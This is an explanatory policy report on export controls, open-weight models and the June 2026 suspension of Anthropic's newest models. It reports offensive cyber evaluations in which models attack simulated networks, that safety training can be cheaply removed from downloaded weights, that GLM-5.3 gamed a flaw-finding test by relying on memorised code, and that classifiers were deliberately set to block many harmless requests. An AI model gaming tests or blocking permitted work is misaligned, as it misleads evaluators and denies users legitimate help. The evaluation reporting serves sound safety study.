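# How frontier AI spreads to allied and mid-sized developers, and how export controls should treat them

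## Who builds frontier AI, who depends on it, and what export controls do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A few firms in the United States and China build these models, which makes those two countries the producer states. Almost every other country is a dependent state, meaning it gets frontier capability mainly from foreign models, chips or cloud services. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use the same terms in *Sovereign by necessity* and note that dependence comes in degrees.

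AI capability spreads from the producers to everyone else through publicly downloadable models, online services, chips, rented computing power, and the movement of people and knowledge. Export controls are laws that determine what may leave a country and who may receive it. The United States designed its AI chip controls with China in mind, but in 2025 and 2026 it also applied controls that reach third countries, many of them allies.

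### What it takes to make and run a model

Training a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), a great deal of text and other data, and staff who know how to run the process. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the original data, staff or training cluster. Some developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify within the terms of its licence. Others offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own computers and selling access over the internet.

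A health ministry in a small European country might pay for an American hosted model to summarise letters from hospitals. An official pastes in a letter, the text goes to a data centre where the provider's chips run the model on it, and a summary comes back in seconds. The ministry has a contract and a password, but it doesn't have the model's weights and hasn't bought any chips. If the provider closes the account, by choice or on its government's orders, the summaries stop. If the ministry had instead put an open-weight model on its own servers, it could carry on, but the model would probably be weaker and the ministry would have to pay for the hardware.

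The Swiss canton of Ticino took this second approach. It adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well short of the frontier, but the adapted version does this job better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Mid-sized developers are firms and national programmes that train or adapt their own models outside the leading laboratories, and much of the argument over export controls concerns them.

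### How concentrated the frontier is

The most quoted figures come from CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, a database of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, first published in April 2026. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's public page, puts ninety per cent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI in those two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the April edition, add that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from there too. CNAS's August update of the page uses "virtually all" instead, and takes its ranking from LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between models' answers. "Virtually all" is safer because the leaderboard changes from week to week, and a single French model in the top fifty would make "all fifty" false.

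The 90 per cent figure comes from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It found about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.) Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, for a lower total of 82 per cent. Because the first method adds up clusters and the second follows shipments, the difference does not show that compute has spread out. On either count, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth.

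Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. A system's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of the largest systems remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI compute and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States therefore also depends on other countries, though it has far more bargaining power than its customers.

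Even the projects that governments launch to escape dependence on foreign AI often rely on foreign companies. CNAS's August *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) tracks 185 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. According to its method memo, the index deliberately excludes the plainest form of dependence, contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial AI, so it would not count a health ministry that only logs in to a commercial model.

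### Degrees of dependence

No state outside the two producers covers every layer for itself. What distinguishes them is which layers they have covered, and on whose terms.

France is probably the closest to being self-sufficient. France's Mistral trains its own models and publishes the weights for some of them, which other governments build on. According to CNAS, Mistral is tied with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for national models, behind Meta's Llama. Mistral also has a cluster in France with 13,800 chips, which Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists as newly live. However, the chips are Nvidia's, and the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 550,000 chips.

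South Korea can also train a large model from scratch. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom built A.X K1 under a government programme and released it under an open licence. The model has 519 billion parameters (in effect, weights), while about two-thirds of the world's from-scratch national models have fewer than 70 billion. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. CNAS judges that all from-scratch national models lag far behind the frontier.

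The United Kingdom runs public programmes for compute, models and data, a combination CNAS finds in only a handful of places. Its AI Security Institute, a state body, can test other countries' models for dangerous abilities. But the UK has only a marginal share of the world's AI supercomputers, as does Japan. Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, though those totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's policy as selective fallback, meaning it keeps some domestic models and compute in reserve while staying inside global supply chains.

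India has eleven projects in the index, more than any other country, and its Sarvam models support Indian languages in health and education. India still relies on foreign capital and chips.

The UAE is harder to classify because it has a great deal of compute but little freedom in how it uses it. It has its own Falcon family of open-weight models, a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, and a framework with the US for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It is well ahead of India in hardware and money. But Oracle provides the cloud, and the UAE had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get the campus.

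Malaysia has no frontier AI developer of its own and matters mainly as a host for chips that foreign companies use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been using 36,000 advanced chips there through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. The arrangement was legal, and it explains why Malaysia is so prominent in American export policy.

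### How a US export control works

American controls on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An American supplier that wants to ship servers full of advanced AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, has to establish several things before shipping them.

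Export controls start with the item, giving each kind of controlled good a classification number. Most high-performance AI chips fall under 3A090 or 4A090, according to Compute Law Blog. A central measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum of TPP over a group of chips.

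The supplier then checks the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and a chip that needs a licence for one group may not need one for another. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China but not Malaysia.

End-use controls can still require a licence because of what an item is for, or whom it is for, whatever the destination. If the Malaysian operator's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the supplier needs a licence even though the servers will never leave Malaysia. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that exporters selling to Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia cannot go by the recipient's address alone.

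If any of these checks triggers a requirement, the supplier applies to BIS for a licence. The outcome then depends largely on the review policy for that type of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses by default and the applicant has to overcome that, while under case-by-case review BIS weighs the particulars. A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled goods. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved some advanced chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to criteria on security, testing and production. Compute Law Blog puts the ceiling for these chips at a TPP of 21,000, along with a limit on memory speed.

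Besides publishing rules for all exporters, the Commerce Department can send a firm a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for a particular item, use or customer. In June 2026 the department used such a letter to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Uncertainty about the standing of these letters was one motive for a bill on BIS licensing that cleared a House committee the same month, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

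"Export" has a wider meaning in this law than in ordinary speech. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines it to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so sending a controlled file abroad over a network counts. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a deemed export. If a California laboratory shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine executes.

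The deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it also exempts fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An allied engineer on a temporary visa at a private laboratory qualifies for neither exemption.

US export controls also apply to goods that never enter the United States. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Two further provisions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, extend them to goods made abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made good comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. Foreign-direct product rules can cover a good with no American parts if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC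 makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Seoul can come under US law for that reason, which is a large part of why Washington can set terms for trade between two other countries.

### What controls on third countries are for

A control that reaches an ally may serve any of three aims, and official statements tend to run them together.

One purpose of export controls on allies is to stop diversion, which means passing a controlled item, or the use of it, to a party barred from it. The concern is that a rival could get controlled items through an ally, and there is some evidence for it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. ByteDance's use of rented chips in Malaysia was not diversion, because no rule barred it, but a government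 that wants to hold back Chinese AI may care about both.

Another aim of export controls is to limit dangerous capabilities wherever they appear, such as a model's ability to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the next administration abandoned that May, was meant to keep advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On this view, controls can make sense even when an ally's government is entirely trustworthy, because the danger comes from criminals on its territory or thieves who might steal weights from a poorly guarded server. But export law is an odd fit for this aim, because it restricts access by location and nationality and so doesn't stop an American criminal in the United States.

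The remaining aim is leverage over the third country itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Miller & Chevalier quote, proposes to export American AI technology "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "alignment diplomacy" for this practice, in which a state accepts security commitments, procurement terms or limits on Chinese technology in exchange for continued access. They cite the UAE as an example.

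One way to tell the aims apart is to ask what the ally would have to do to get the control lifted. If it would be enough to prove that the chips are still on site and that no barred party is using them, the control is meant to prevent diversion. If the ally would have to prove that it has good safeguards and secure storage, the concern is dangerous capability. If the demand has nothing to do with the item, such as a vote, a tariff or a purchase, the control is leverage. Conditions often serve more than one aim. The UAE's limits on cooperation with China plausibly reduce the risk of diversion, and they also commit the country to one side.

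The classification matters because allies react to controls, and some already have. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has called for a "third way" in which India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states would pool computing power and investment to depend less on the two producers. If a control pushes friendly countries towards other suppliers, that harm has to be weighed against whatever the control prevents. It may be justified for one aim and not for another, so we need to ask which of the three aims, if any, justify export controls on friendly countries.

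## Open-weight models and what a download transfers

A country that wants to depend less on American providers can download a capable model today without waiting for Macron's "third way", although the most capable downloadable models come from China. No government can easily cut off this access, because everyone who downloads a model keeps a working copy.

### From release to product

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the usual order, starting with a hosted model on 16 July 2026. On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). From then on anyone could copy the files.

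Whoever copies the weights still has to serve the model, which means loading them onto suitable chips and running software that takes requests and returns answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, did this to evaluate GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had no say in the matter. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without calling Z.ai's service. A user without servers can pay a company that hosts open models. That feels much like using ChatGPT, except that several companies can sell access to the same model and the customer can switch between them.

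Most organisations then fine-tune the model for a particular use by continuing its training on their own examples. This shifts the weights slightly and costs far less than training from scratch. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, made its Composer 2 model this way from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Singapore switched its national model, SEA-LION, to a base model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The finished product can carry a new name and give no sign of which model it was built on.

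Licences for open-weight models differ a good deal. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Kimi K3 has a new licence. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on 20 November 2026.

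### What the weights leave out

The weights hold whatever the model learned, so a copy is as capable as the original, but they do not show how the model was trained. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reserves "fully open-source" for models whose developers also release the code and the training data. Few developers of leading models do, and without the code and data, the holder of an open-weight model cannot repeat the training that produced it.

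GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, shows how much that missing knowledge matters. Z.ai said the new model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the later phase in which developers set a model tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had a model built on the same base, but they lacked the practice environments and the people who knew how to use them, and two months later Z.ai had a much stronger model.

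A mid-sized developer that builds on open weights skips the most expensive stage of training but relies permanently on another company to update the base model. South Korea evidently thinks that reliance matters, since it reportedly cut the internet company Naver from its national model programme for using components trained by others. The National Law Review, which mentions the case, adds that a "sovereign" model built on an American or Chinese base inherits the legal exposure of the base model's home country.

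### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

A download also comes without chips. How many a model needs depends first on its size in memory, and for Kimi K3 the sum is short. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes 4 bits, or half a byte, then

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB.

The weights take up 1,400 GB, so holding them in memory requires at least 18 AI chips with 80 GB each, or five newer chips with 288 GB each.

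Four bits per weight is the right figure to start from. Many developers release their weights at 8 or 16 bits and leave others to compress them, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes a model trained with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, in a format called MXFP4. Willison notes that the files on Hugging Face come to 1.56 TB. That is more than 4 bits per weight would take, because MXFP4 also stores a shared scaling factor with each small block of numbers, and some parts of the model probably stay at higher precision. At 1.56 TB, the minimum rises to 20 of the smaller chips or six of the larger ones.

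K3 also needs working memory beyond what its weights take up. While it answers, it needs memory for the text it is processing, which can run to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it needs this separately for each user it is serving. AI servers usually have eight chips. At 288 GB per chip, that gives about 2.3 TB, which leaves roughly 0.7 TB free after loading the weights, so one good server can run one copy of K3.

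K3 takes less computation to run than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with layers split into 896 sub-networks, called experts, of which it uses 16 for any one token. It therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. Outsiders have compressed the model. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at about 2.5 bits per parameter so that K3 fits on a single server of eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip. Compression of that kind usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

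A ministry, a bank or a university could afford a server of this sort, whereas a frontier training cluster has around 100,000 chips. The government cloud in Abu Dhabi, with its 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, could hold several hundred copies of K3. Serving a whole population would take many more chips than serving a ministry, and they would usually still be American chips, subject to US export controls.

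### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of the download depends on how the model compares with the hosted models it might replace. Developers' own comparisons tend to make their models look better than they are. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It had appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

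CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed a method from school testing known as item response theory. The method treats each model as a pupil with a single level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

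p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI worked out the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each domain equal weight, and then looked for the American model with the same ability as DeepSeek's. The match was GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that gives GPT-5.5 well over ten times the odds of solving a given task.

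The gap was very uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on every mathematics test, about the same as the American models. It scored 44 per cent on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI built PortBench and has never published it, so no developer could have trained on the answers. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. These are good reasons to prefer its figure to DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls and so has a stake in how the race with China looks.

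British results point the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The table compares these results with CAISI's.

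| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

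Kimi K3 is larger than either and did better. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights were released, and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps between entry and goal, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

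The hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, which ordinary customers cannot do. The simulated network had no defenders. Despite these limits, the assessment is a useful check on Moonshot's own table, where K3 is within a few points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on most tests of coding and office work. Moonshot acknowledges in its notes that Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 per cent of the tasks in one long coding benchmark, which may have lowered its score.

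GLM-5.3 then narrowed the cyber gap again. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, it produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and judged it too dangerous for general release. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat that spring's jump in cyber capability. On this benchmark, GLM-5.3 did so about four months later. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers and benefits from alarm about them, but the security company Irregular also recorded its best result yet for an open-weight model when GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios.

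In a separate test, Irregular had the model look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorised. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular has seen closed models do this as well. Scores on public code may therefore overstate how well any of these models would find flaws in software they have never seen.

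The best estimate for 2026 is probably that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to eight months, with the lower end applying to cyber security. That shorter lag makes it harder to limit dangerous capability. If Chinese developers keep publishing their models, Washington delays an ally's access to similar capability by only roughly half a year when it withholds an American model.

Open models from outside China are weaker. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish American ones, but Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, judges them not as good as the Chinese models. The National Law Review describes the current flagship of France's Mistral as a strong open-weight model that falls short of the frontier. Before K3, two Kimi models and then GLM-5.2 led the open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Three days after K3's launch,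 Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model and promised to release its weights.

### Who builds on open weights

Several governments already build on Chinese models. Besides Singapore's SEA-LION, the UAE's K2-Think is built on Qwen. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own Qwen-based model in mid-June 2026, within days of the American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the timing as a deliberate response. The announcement may have been one, but a model takes longer than a few days to make, so Rio must have chosen its base before the order. American open models still underlie more than a third of the sovereign projects that use an open base.

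Price is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even at equal cost, a firm has reasons to choose open weights if it wants to keep its data in-house or be sure that nobody will change the model it uses.

Figures for overall adoption are large but hard to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads and is the base for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. The USCC paper counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives and finds that seven of the ten most downloaded models in late 2025 came from Chinese laboratories, as longform.social reports. However, each derivative counts equally, whether it is a national model or a student's experiment,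 and download totals include automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly.

The most quoted figure for the use of Chinese open-weight models, 61 per cent, comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models rose from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage "among the top models" in 2026. Other writers have dropped that qualification and cite the figure as a share of all OpenRouter traffic.

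Even with the qualification, one routing platform is a poor sample of global use. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare models and watch prices, while a large company with a contract at OpenAI or Anthropic sends its requests there directly. OpenRouter's figures omit those direct requests, which overstates the Chinese share. They also omit downloaded models that people run on their own servers, which understates it, and the House committees stress this second problem. Traffic is also a poor measure of spending, since a customer who pays a thirtieth of the price can afford to send far more requests. Chinese models clearly have a large share among developers who shop around, but nobody has a reliable figure for the rest of the market.

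### The American argument over Chinese models

In a seven-month investigation, the House committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They concluded that American firms use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open model competes on price and performance. They believe China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on it, and they compare this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid billions to remove. They attribute much of China's progress to distillation of American models.

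The committees' 12 recommendations include a national initiative for American open-weight models, backed by public compute, and a requirement to record which models a product contains. An October order already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models and to cover federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Anysphere has told the committees that it may phase out the Chinese models it uses because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

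Four months earlier, technology companies had argued in a joint letter of 27 July that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any single frontier model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* reproduces the letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published. CNAS (2026) points out that the letter never mentions China. Nvidia benefits from open models whoever trains them, since people mostly run them on its chips. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that domestic rules penalising them would give other countries the lead.

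The committees and the companies both want more American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September has the same aim and would also publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The committees and the companies disagree about how much of a danger a model's Chinese origin is in itself. The committees' public evidence on this is thin. They warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests would miss, but Uren objects that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all its models' output as untrusted, which is sensible with American models too.

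Their better-supported worry is misuse. They cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But a ban on Chinese models in American government systems would not have protected those banks, because procurement rules don't bind attackers and the weights were already public.

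The effect on allied developers depends largely on how Washington would define a "Chinese-developed" model. If the term covers anything fine-tuned from Qwen, a Singaporean firm that builds on SEA-LION could lose American federal customers, and so could an American contractor that uses its product. If it covers only the originals, a Chinese model could return under another name, which is what the committees fear. CNAS wants the government to gather better evidence about the risks while acting against the Chinese developers directly, rather than banning Chinese models or ignoring them.

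### No recall, and no guarantee of a next version

AISI notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the power to shut out a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. If Z.ai deleted GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, the copies on other people's servers would still work, and so would every model derived from them. A determined user who has the weights can also use further training to remove the refusals Z.ai trained into the model, which the committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

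A government can still ban the use of a model on its territory or in its offices and punish those who disobey, but it cannot get the downloaded file back. The weight controls that BIS wrote into the AI Diffusion Rule covered only advanced closed models, according to the National Law Review. The permanence of a download also protects a dependent state, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy of K3 that the state already holds.

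Developers may not release the weights of later versions. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security firms examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it could have withheld them for longer. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Developers may also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Chinese developers are making heavy losses, according to the House committees, and a company that needs revenue has reason to keep its best model for paying customers. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable hedge for dependent states than commonly assumed, but also a more politically exposed one.

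If releases stopped, a state that relies on this hedge would feel the effects gradually. If the last open model trailed the frontier by six months at release, the state would be eighteen months behind a year later, assuming the frontier kept its pace. Routine work such as summarising hospital letters would carry on as before. The state's cyber defenders would suffer sooner, because attackers would have newer tools. The state could slow the decline by training the old model further, as Z.ai did with the base of GLM-5.2, but only if it already had the people and the compute.

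## Access to hosted models and the June 2026 shutdown

Customers of a hosted model can use a new version as soon as the provider releases it, but they have no copy to fall back on if they lose access. On 12 June 2026, customers worldwide lost access to Anthropic's two newest models within hours after the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter.

### What the provider keeps

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, but nobody can take back the outputs customers have already received, such as a translation or a working piece of software.

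The provider can also keep a record of what customers send. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it began holding customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic admits that this does real harm to its relations with customers. A ministry that used Fable 5 to summarise hospital letters would have to let an American company keep the text for a month.

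Providers also decide which requests to answer. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and block them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, and it passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These handoffs are probably the "fallbacks" that Moonshot mentioned when it compared Kimi K3 with Fable 5.

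Several parties can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model. The developer can close the customer's account or retire the model. Many customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and the cloud company can also cut them off. A government with authority over either company can order it to end access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already restricted a model by its own choice. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools for finding them.

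The launch partners were American organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used Mythos Preview as a hosted model, through Anthropic or one of the three clouds. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in credits.

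Britain was among the first allies to get access to Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute evaluated the model, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The Paypers reported in *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK financial institutions* that Anthropic had also promised access to British financial institutions.

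Anthropic gave allies their main opening on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. The new members included power, water, health care and communications providers, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names neither the organisations nor their countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Catenaa, a minor news site, adds New Zealand and six more European countries. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, so some may still have been waiting for access when the Commerce Department intervened ten days later.

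### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

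Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

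Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. The government then lifted the restrictions in stages.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
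| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for any foreign national | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Nobody | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | Nobody until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

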